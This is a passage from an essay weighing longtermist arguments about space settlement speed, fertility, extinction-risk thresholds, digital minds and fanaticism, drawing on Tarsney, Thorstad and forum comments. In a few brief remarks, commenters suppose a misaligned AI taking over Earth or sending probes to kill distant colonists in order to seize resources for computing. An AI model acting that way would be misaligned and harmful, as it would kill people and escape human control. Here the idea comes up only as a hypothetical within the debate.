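| 0.001 | 9.5% | 0.00034 | 0.000012 |
| 0.0001 | 1% | 3.3 | 0.0005 |
| 0.00001 | 0.1% | 33,000 | 4.1 |
| 0.000001 | 0.01% | 47 million | 41,000 |

Replacing Tarsney's settlement speed with Thorstad's slower one changes which option is better only if the long-run risk is between about 0.14 and 1.34 per cent per century. Above that range, public health is better at both speeds, and below it, preventing extinction is. At an annual risk of one in a million, which Thorstad himself used for a safe future in his work on the time of perils, preventing extinction is still about 41,000 times better.

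Slower expansion changes the population estimate much more than it changes the choice. At that same risk, treating the whole galaxy as full from the start would overstate the value of survival by a factor of about 2.6 if settlers travelled at a tenth of light speed, and about 3,000 if they travelled at Thorstad's speed. At his speed, settlers would need 26 million years to reach the far edge of the galaxy, and humanity would have about five chances in a trillion of lasting that long. As Thorstad claims, carrying capacity is a very poor guide to population here, but correcting for this still leaves the long-term option far ahead.

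Other uncertain numbers could outweigh the slowdown. Raising p 8,000-fold, from 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ to 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰, would cancel it, and Tarsney derives values between 6.4 × 10⁻¹⁴ and 8 × 10⁻¹⁰ from Millett and Snyder-Beattie's biosecurity estimates. The break-even risk also depends less on how fast people settle other stars than on whether they settle them at all. If settlement advanced at the speed of the Voyager 1 spacecraft, almost ninety times more slowly than Thorstad assumes, the break-even risk would be about 0.0000005, still some forty times higher than if nobody left the solar system.

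Thorstad's two assumptions about distance also imply very different densities of stars. If stars are five light-years apart, there is roughly one for every 125 cubic light-years. This is about 360 times the density he takes from Tarsney, who spreads the galaxy's stars evenly through a sphere 130,000 light-years in radius, most of which is nearly empty. Near break-even, most of the value comes from within a few hundred light-years of Earth, where the higher density is more realistic. Using the higher density raises the threshold for slow settlement to about 0.00006 per year, or 0.6 per cent per century. Slower settlement would still lower the threshold by a factor of 9.5, but from a higher starting point.

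### Would the average colony set the pace?

The thousand-year wait has a large effect because it recurs at every step. A one-time delay makes little difference. Tarsney calculates that postponing the start of settlement by 500 years lowers the threshold from 0.000135 to 0.000133. Similarly, if every planet took a thousand years to fill but some ships went on without waiting, the threshold would be about 0.00013. Thorstad's result therefore depends on the assumption that nobody leaves a colony until it is mature.

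That may be true of the average colony, but the fastest colonies may set the speed of the frontier. If one colony waits a thousand years and its neighbour sends out ships after two hundred, the neighbour's settlers can reach the next stars first. They may also pass on their taste for moving, making people at the frontier more eager to travel than those behind them. Suppose the quickest colonies wait 200 years and their ships take another 50 to cover five light-years. The frontier then moves at 2% of light speed, and with Tarsney's star densities the threshold rises from 0.000014 to about 0.00004. Planets along the way could fill up later without much loss of value.

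People also migrate for reasons other than crowding. Some may leave to practise a religion or escape a government, and they would have no reason to wait until land ran short. But a young colony would still need enough people and industry to build a starship, and nobody knows how long that would take.

In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad argues that a spacefaring population would have to be "quite aggressively focused on expansion" to keep setting out in every direction for many centuries. The descendants of eager settlers may not share their ancestors' enthusiasm, just as children may leave high-fertility groups on Earth. But the frontier can keep moving as long as a few colonies near it want to go on, whereas a high-fertility group must retain most of its children to overtake everyone else. Low fertility is a more serious obstacle, because a colony with below-replacement fertility won't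 fill its planet or have many settlers to send.

Digital minds could avoid some of these limits. Thorstad suggests that digital populations programmed to value expansion would be far more likely than humans to approach the largest size their resources allow. He concludes that people who value such minds may want to focus on their development and safety, even at the expense of future humans. He leaves readers to judge that conclusion.

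### Settlement and extinction risk

The models also use the same r for a civilisation on one planet and for one spread over thousands of stars. If settlement itself makes extinction less likely, r should fall as the sphere grows. Because the value depends on r⁴, even a modest fall would matter.

Thorstad argues that settlement would do little to end the present period of danger. Settling a second planet would help protect humanity from asteroids and supervolcanoes, which are very unlikely to destroy two planets in quick succession. But Ord puts all natural extinction risk over the next century at one in ten thousand, compared with a total existential risk of one in six. Engineered diseases and misaligned artificial intelligence (AI whose goals conflict with human interests) account for much of the rest. Thorstad doubts that an AI able to take over Earth would be unable to overcome a few colonists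 on Mars. He accepts that people spread over many star systems might be safer, but only after many millennia. That concession matters more for Tarsney's calculation, in which most of the value near break-even arises tens or hundreds of thousands of years from now.

Rendall (2024), in *Space settlement and the time of perils*, argues that at least some settlements would probably survive. Great distances would make war between planets difficult and often pointless. Dangerous information, such as a computer virus or a misaligned AI, could travel at the speed of light, but somebody would have to receive it. Some groups would leave Earth for religious, moral or aesthetic reasons, or to protect humanity from extinction, and many of them would cut off communication. They might use superintelligent systems to keep hostile messages out. Others might give up modern technology, or lose it in a disaster,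 and live on for a long time. Humanity could have a large future even if only a minority of settlements survived.

A commenter called titotal replied that an AI would not need anyone to receive a message, because it could send a probe to kill the colonists, which is much easier than sending a colony. Rendall answered that an attacker would need strange motives to hunt down hermits, and that distance would favour the defenders. Titotal thought the same motives that might lead an AI to kill isolated islanders on Earth, such as wanting every resource for computing, could lead it to attack a colony on Pluto. Titotal's argument seems stronger within the solar system, since a spacecraft can already reach Pluto in about ten years and a colony there would be far more fragile than a city on Earth.

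Another commenter, Kai Williams, questioned whether settlers could survive a return to simple technology on a planet where they need machines to stay alive. Williams added that early colonies might depend on supplies from Earth. Arepo, who was more sympathetic to Rendall, replied that a colony need not be permanently independent, since it could outlast a nuclear winter or a pandemic and then send people back to Earth.

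The protection depends on how closely the risks are linked. If ten settlements each have an even chance of being destroyed, and their fates are independent, the chance of losing all ten is about 0.1 per cent. If there is also a 5 per cent chance of a disaster that reaches every settlement, the total is slightly above 5 per cent, and adding more settlements cannot bring it below 5 per cent. Rendall's isolated colonies would help against diseases and ideologies, and perhaps against some forms of AI, but not against vacuum collapse, a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would spread and destroy everything it reached.

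JordanStone, another commenter, argued that settlement could even increase the danger. Any one colony might build self-replicating weapons or a hostile superintelligence that could destroy all the others, and nobody could police colonies many light-years apart. Rendall objected that attackers may not have the advantage, and noted that most scholars of the balance between attack and defence on Earth think it tends to favour defence.

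If JordanStone is right, the speed of settlement may not matter. Suppose each settled star has the same annual chance, a, of starting a disaster that destroys every colony. The expected number of inhabited star-years before such a disaster is 1/a at any speed, because faster settlers reach more stars but also meet disaster sooner. With Tarsney's values for p and vₛ, the long-term option is better if a is below about one in 1.7 billion.

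But if Rendall is right, the fall in risk could outweigh Thorstad's correction even if it came late. Suppose risk stays at 1 per cent per century for the first ten thousand years of settlement, the time slow settlers take to travel fifty light-years, and then drops to 0.01 per cent. Humanity has about a 37 per cent chance of surviving the first period, and the long-term option is worth about 15,000 times as much as public health. If risk dropped only to 0.1 per cent, the long-term option would still be worth 1.7 times as much. With no drop, public health would be about 1,900 times better.

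## Does a small chance of a vast population restore the case?

Nobody knows whether fertility will recover or whether people will ever leave the solar system. A longtermist can therefore accept that Thorstad's low projections are the most likely and still value the future very highly, because a large enough population adds a great deal to expected value even at a low probability.

Ord made this reply in his comments on Thorstad's paper. He agreed that longtermists should add permanent population collapse to the cases they consider, but predicted that it "won't change the EV [expected value] much". The arithmetic supports him. Suppose humanity either follows MacAskill's path on Earth, with 5 × 10¹⁶ future lives, or declines to extinction after another 25 billion births. If the probability of decline is 90 per cent, the expected number of lives is 5 × 10¹⁵, still a tenth of MacAskill's figure.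 A thousandfold reduction would require a 99.9 per cent probability of decline.

Ord suggested that critics would do better to accept the estimates as averages and question expected value itself. Much of the average comes from the extreme tail of the distribution, so it may be very far from what will probably happen.

### Digital minds

Ryan Greenblatt gave a reason to take large populations seriously in his May 2025 reply to Mathers. Various people, including longtermists, want to eventually create vast numbers of digital minds, and he sees no clear group that opposes this. He also sees no strong analogy between low fertility today and how a future civilisation would use the resources of space.

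The second point is hard to dispute. Copying a digital mind would take hardware and energy, but nobody would have to give up years of work to raise it. Thorstad accepts that digital populations might expand where human ones would not.

Greenblatt's evidence about what people want is weaker. Nobody yet knows how to create a digital mind on purpose, so the lack of organised opposition is little evidence of how people will react once someone can. The enthusiasts would also need to control enormous resources. On the total view, these minds would add value only if they were conscious and had good lives. Greenblatt does not quantify any of this.

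Digital minds could also weaken Thorstad's argument about risk. Bentham's Bulldog argues that even a spacefaring civilisation doomed to destroy itself after 10,000 years might first create enormous numbers of happy minds. The strength of this reply depends on how soon those minds appear. In one scenario from the literature, computers powered by a star support 10²⁵ lives at a time. At an extinction risk of 20 per cent per century, such a population around the Sun would last about four centuries on average, for a total of 4 × 10²⁵ lives. If it has only a 1 per cent chance of existing and would take a thousand years to build, the expected number is still about 4 × 10²². If it would take ten thousand years, the number drops to about 8 × 10¹³, because humanity would almost certainly die out first.

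### Shedding zeros

In December 2025, Bentham's Bulldog applied the small-probability reply to population size. He doubts that people will try to fill space with as many happy minds as possible. But if there is a 1 per cent chance that they will, Thorstad's objection reduces the expected number of future lives by a factor of only 100, which is very little when one of Bostrom's estimates is 10⁵² lives. He also considers a smaller total of 10³⁰ lives, which he gives a 1 per cent chance of being right. He then divides by 100 for Thorstad's arguments about risk and by 100 again for those about population. That leaves 10²⁴ expected lives, so lowering the risk of extinction by one in a billion would still be worth 10¹⁵ lives.

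Thorstad had already answered replies of this kind in February 2025, when he spoke to Pierson and Gibert on *#18 David Thorstad*, an episode of their bioethics podcast Bio(un)ethical. He said that almost every time he presents a paper, someone asks whether they could accept his point and still be a longtermist. They might give large populations a probability of 10⁻⁸, losing eight orders of magnitude, and then give the time of perils hypothesis a probability of 10⁻⁹, losing nine more. (The automatic transcript has "10 to the 8th" and "10 to the 9th", but only negative powers make sense.) If longtermism starts with a lead of ten or fifteen orders of magnitude, it stays ahead after either loss but not after both. Thorstad calls this strategy "shedding zeros" and is building a book around it.

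Both sides are right about the arithmetic, so the outcome depends on how many orders of magnitude each objection takes off the expected number of lives. In MacAskill's Earth scenario, the population stays at ten billion. A 1 per cent chance of that population gives 5 × 10¹⁴ expected lives if humanity is certain to last five hundred million years. At a constant risk of 1 per cent per century, the formula v(1 − r)/r gives the same population 10¹² expected lives, and a 1 per cent chance of it adds 10¹⁰, which is fewer than the 20 to 30 billion births in the pessimistic projection. If there is also a 10 per cent chance that the risk becomes negligible, the total rises to 5 × 10¹³.

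The same two chances reduce the solar system's 10²⁷ lives to 10²⁴, whereas the chances Thorstad mentioned in the podcast reduce them to 10¹⁰. The next table converts these totals into lives per $100 spent on preventing extinction. It uses Greaves and MacAskill's estimate for biosecurity, which implies that $100 lowers the risk of extinction by about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶. It counts only the outcome in which humanity is both numerous and safe.

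| Region and maximum total | Chance of full population | Chance of negligible risk | Expected lives | Lives per $100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth, 5 × 10¹⁶ | 1% | 10% | 5 × 10¹³ | 0.01 |
| Solar system, 10²⁷ | 1% | 10% | 10²⁴ | 200 million |
| Solar system, 10²⁷ | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁹ | 10¹⁰ | 0.000002 |

Bed nets save 0.025 lives per $100, so biosecurity needs about 10¹⁴ expected future lives to match them. For a population limited to Earth, biosecurity falls slightly short even with fairly generous probabilities. For the solar system, it saves more lives in expectation if the chance that the population is both full and safe is above roughly 10⁻¹³. Thorstad's probabilities for these two conditions multiply to 10⁻¹⁷, which is ten thousand times too low. A longtermist who gives each condition a one-in-a-million chance would still find biosecurity more cost-effective.

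Multiplying the two chances assumes that they are independent, meaning that safety makes a full population neither more nor less likely. That is doubtful, because a benign superintelligence might suppress other dangers and also make it easy to settle space or create digital minds. If a full population always came with safety, the joint chance in the table's first two rows would be 1 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent, and the totals would be ten times higher. In the third row, if the less likely condition never occurred without the other, the joint chance would be 10⁻⁹ and the total would be 10¹⁸ lives, a hundred million times higher than before. The joint chance could also be lower than the product, for example if a civilisation became safe by limiting its own growth. Thorstad can therefore add up the lost zeros only where his objections concern independent uncertainties.

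The table also shows how much depends on one favourable outcome. In *How bad would human extinction be?*, written for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, Muñoz Morán (2023) found the same pattern in a wider set of models. He built twenty scenarios by combining different paths for risk with different paths for the growth of value, including cubic growth like that of Tarsney's expanding sphere. Reducing risk has vast value in only some of them, and each of those needs many assumptions. One is that the reduction lasts a long time, which he thinks may be implausible. He concludes that, depending on which scenarios people allow and how they weight them, "astronomical value might be off the table after all".

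### Where the probabilities come from

Much of this debate has taken place on blogs and in forum comments. Trammell, a commenter who knows Thorstad well, told Mathers that people familiar with the literature at first saw little in Thorstad's arguments that needed an answer. He added that by the time a response seemed worthwhile, most of the few people working on the case for longtermism had moved on, mainly to questions about AI.

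The philosopher Richard Chappell (2025), in *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out*, defends the small-probability reply as a general rule. Suppose someone is 99 per cent confident in a model on which little is at stake, and gives the remaining 1 per cent to a model on which the stakes are enormous. The second model then determines the expected value, unless an equally enormous harm cancels it out. A critic therefore has to show that the scenario most favourable to longtermism is "not just unlikely, but vanishingly so". Chappell thinks Thorstad overlooked this when he called the time of perils hypothesis "probably false" and the arguments for it "inconclusive".

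One reader, tobycrisford, objected that confidence in a very long future requires absurdly low estimates of risk in later centuries. He withdrew the objection after noticing that risk could fall gradually. Suppose that, from the second century on, people who reach century N face a 1/N chance of extinction in it. The chance of surviving N centuries is then also 1/N, and the expected number of centuries is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which has no upper limit. But this sum grows so slowly that it reaches only 16 over MacAskill's five million centuries. With ten billion people in every century, that is 1.6 × 10¹¹ expected lives. The population also has to grow for this gradual fall in risk to produce a vast future.

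Thorstad replied to Chappell and Bentham's Bulldog in *Epistemics (Part 10)*, published on his blog Reflective Altruism on 26 December 2025. He says they use a "nontrivial probability gambit", in which they give a bold claim a probability such as 1 per cent without offering substantial new evidence for it. He argues that anyone can do the same for a rival claim, and invents a "time of carols" in which everyone in the future is tied up and forced to listen to endless Christmas carols. He thinks the sensible response is to argue that this scenario is implausible, and he wants longtermists to argue that their own scenarios are plausible. He adds that most detailed claims about the far future must have tiny probabilities, because so many of them exclude one another.

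That last point applies more to precise scenarios than to broad ones. If a million futures exclude one another, their average probability is at most one in a million, but "the population becomes very large" covers many of them. In the comments, David Mathers made a similar point about the time of perils hypothesis. Humanity could become safe in many ways, and people have a lasting reason to aim for safety because they generally don't want humanity to die out, whereas nobody has a comparable reason to bring about the time of carols.

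The possibility of a vast but miserable population is a more serious problem. On the total view, it would count against preventing extinction. If there is a 1 per cent chance of 10²⁷ good lives and a 0.9 per cent chance of 10²⁷ lives that are as bad as the others are good, the net value is that of a 0.1 per cent chance of the good outcome. This reduces the expected value by another factor of ten. The reduction is large only if the two chances are almost exactly equal, and the net value is negative if the bad outcome is more likely.

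Chappell objected in the comments that he had only been explaining how expected value works, and that his 1 per cent was an illustration. He also rejected Thorstad's view of who has to provide the evidence, arguing that people start from different judgements about what is plausible and that neither side may treat its own as the default.

Thorstad replied to him in the same comment thread on 29 December. He said he tries to be precise about relative plausibility when writing for effective altruists, who often state their personal probabilities. He leaves such probabilities out of academic papers because his arguments do not adequately support a particular figure and referees would make him remove it. He prefers to call an argument inconclusive and let readers decide how improbable its conclusion is.

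He added that most of his academic readers are more sceptical of longtermism than he is, and that he often tries to word his papers more cautiously than they appear in print. The submitted draft of "Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk" claimed that, under many assumptions, the corrected value of reducing existential risk would be "far from astronomical". A referee objected that this was too weak, because the only assumptions worth considering made the value extremely small. Thorstad changed the sentence to say that, under many assumptions, short-termist interventions would be more valuable than longtermist ones, even in models that leading effective altruists had proposed.

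Mathers replied that an author can decline to state his own probability of a vast population and still tell readers how low it would have to be for his argument to succeed. This seems right, because a reader who learns only that a vast population is unlikely cannot tell whether Thorstad has reduced the expected value of preventing extinction by a factor of 100 or 10^20.

A few generations of low fertility make it reasonable to doubt that humans will fill the solar system, but they cannot justify a probability as low as 10⁻⁸, especially when digital minds might fill it instead. Bentham's Bulldog, however, offers little support for his estimate of 1 per cent. Greenblatt's argument about people's aims is a reason to take the possibility seriously, but it does not show how likely it is.

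Longtermists multiply the chance of reaching lasting safety by the value of the future that would follow. Vasco Grilo, another commenter, replied to Greenblatt that he knows of no model that shows how much reducing near-term risk raises that chance. He expects the increase to be very small, because an action that prevents extinction in one year may only postpone it to the next.

The relevant figure is the chance of a vast future in the cases where the action prevents extinction. Suppose humanity has a 10 per cent chance of lasting safety overall, but a world that narrowly escapes one engineered pandemic has only a 0.1 per cent chance because another is likely to follow. The action is then worth a hundredth of what the 10 per cent figure suggests. Bentham's Bulldog allows for this by including a 10 per cent chance that nothing else would have killed humanity first, but he doesn't defend that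 number.

### Fanaticism

Fanaticism is the willingness to base a choice on a tiny probability of an enormous benefit. Critics often compare it to Pascal's Wager, the argument that even a small chance of infinite reward in heaven makes it rational to believe in God.

Tarsney shows how easily longtermism can come to depend on such probabilities. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his paper gives an example from his settlement model, in which there is at least a one-in-a-thousand chance that the annual risk is no higher than one in a million, and at least a one-in-a-million chance that the average settled star supports 10²⁵ lives at a time. The long-term option is then over a hundred billion times better than public health. Thorstad's slower settlement could reduce this by a factor of at most 8,000, so the long-term option would still be more than ten million times better.

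The probabilities behind this result are extremely small. Tarsney assumed that $1 million raises the chance of surviving the next thousand years by 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. If the two favourable conditions are independent and have only their minimum probabilities, the chance that the money saves humanity and such a future follows is about 2 × 10⁻²³. Tarsney concludes that longtermism looks robust for people who simply maximise expected value, while for others it may depend on empirical claims that are plausible but not obvious.

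Some philosophers recommend ignoring probabilities below a threshold. Reflective Altruism cites thresholds of about 10⁻⁵ from the Marquis de Condorcet, 10⁻⁶ from the mathematician Émile Borel, and 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ from the philosopher Bradley Monton. Greaves and MacAskill think that longtermism can hold under any plausible threshold, at least when a whole society is deciding. They argue that wearing a helmet to avoid a one-in-a-million risk of death is not fanatical, and suggest that $1 billion of well-targeted spending would have at least a one-in-100,000 chance of averting an existential catastrophe from artificial intelligence.

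Thorstad objects that this accounts for only one source of uncertainty. Averting the catastrophe produces a vast future only if the population also becomes large and the risk falls. With the table's chances of 1 and 10 per cent, the probability that the billion dollars leads to such a future is 10⁻⁸, well above Monton's threshold but below the other two. With chances of 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁹, the probability is 10⁻²², far below all three.

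Thresholds also have problems. At the table's higher chances, a $100 gift to biosecurity has a probability of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ of securing a vast and safe future, so Monton's rule would ignore that chance. The $250 billion programme it helps fund has a probability of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰, which the rule would count. Whether the donor is a fanatic then depends on whether she considers her own gift or the whole programme.

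Bentham's Bulldog accepts fanaticism and argues that any chance of infinitely many happy minds makes the expected number of future people infinite. A commenter pointed out that expected value then can't rank preventing extinction above other options. Some chance of infinite value remains whatever anyone does, so every option, including buying bed nets, has infinite expected value.

In another post, Bentham's Bulldog argued that people who are unsure whether fanaticism is correct should mostly act as if it were. Thorstad thinks this applies the same gambit to a moral question, and that each use takes more zeros off the estimated value of longtermist options. The loss matters especially to people who recognise duties besides doing the most good. Greaves and MacAskill argue that such people should still favour the long term when the stakes are high enough, but their argument requires longtermist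 options to be much better than the alternatives, so those options can lose fewer zeros before it fails.

Small probabilities can also favour interventions other than preventing extinction. Chappell applies his rule to Alexandrie and Eden's estimate that saving lives and adding capital could do about a thousand times as much good as biosecurity. If their model had roughly a one in a thousand chance of being right, those interventions would be as valuable as biosecurity. The true chance may be much lower, but a longtermist who relies on unlikely models of a vast population cannot dismiss Alexandrie and Eden's model just because it is unlikely.
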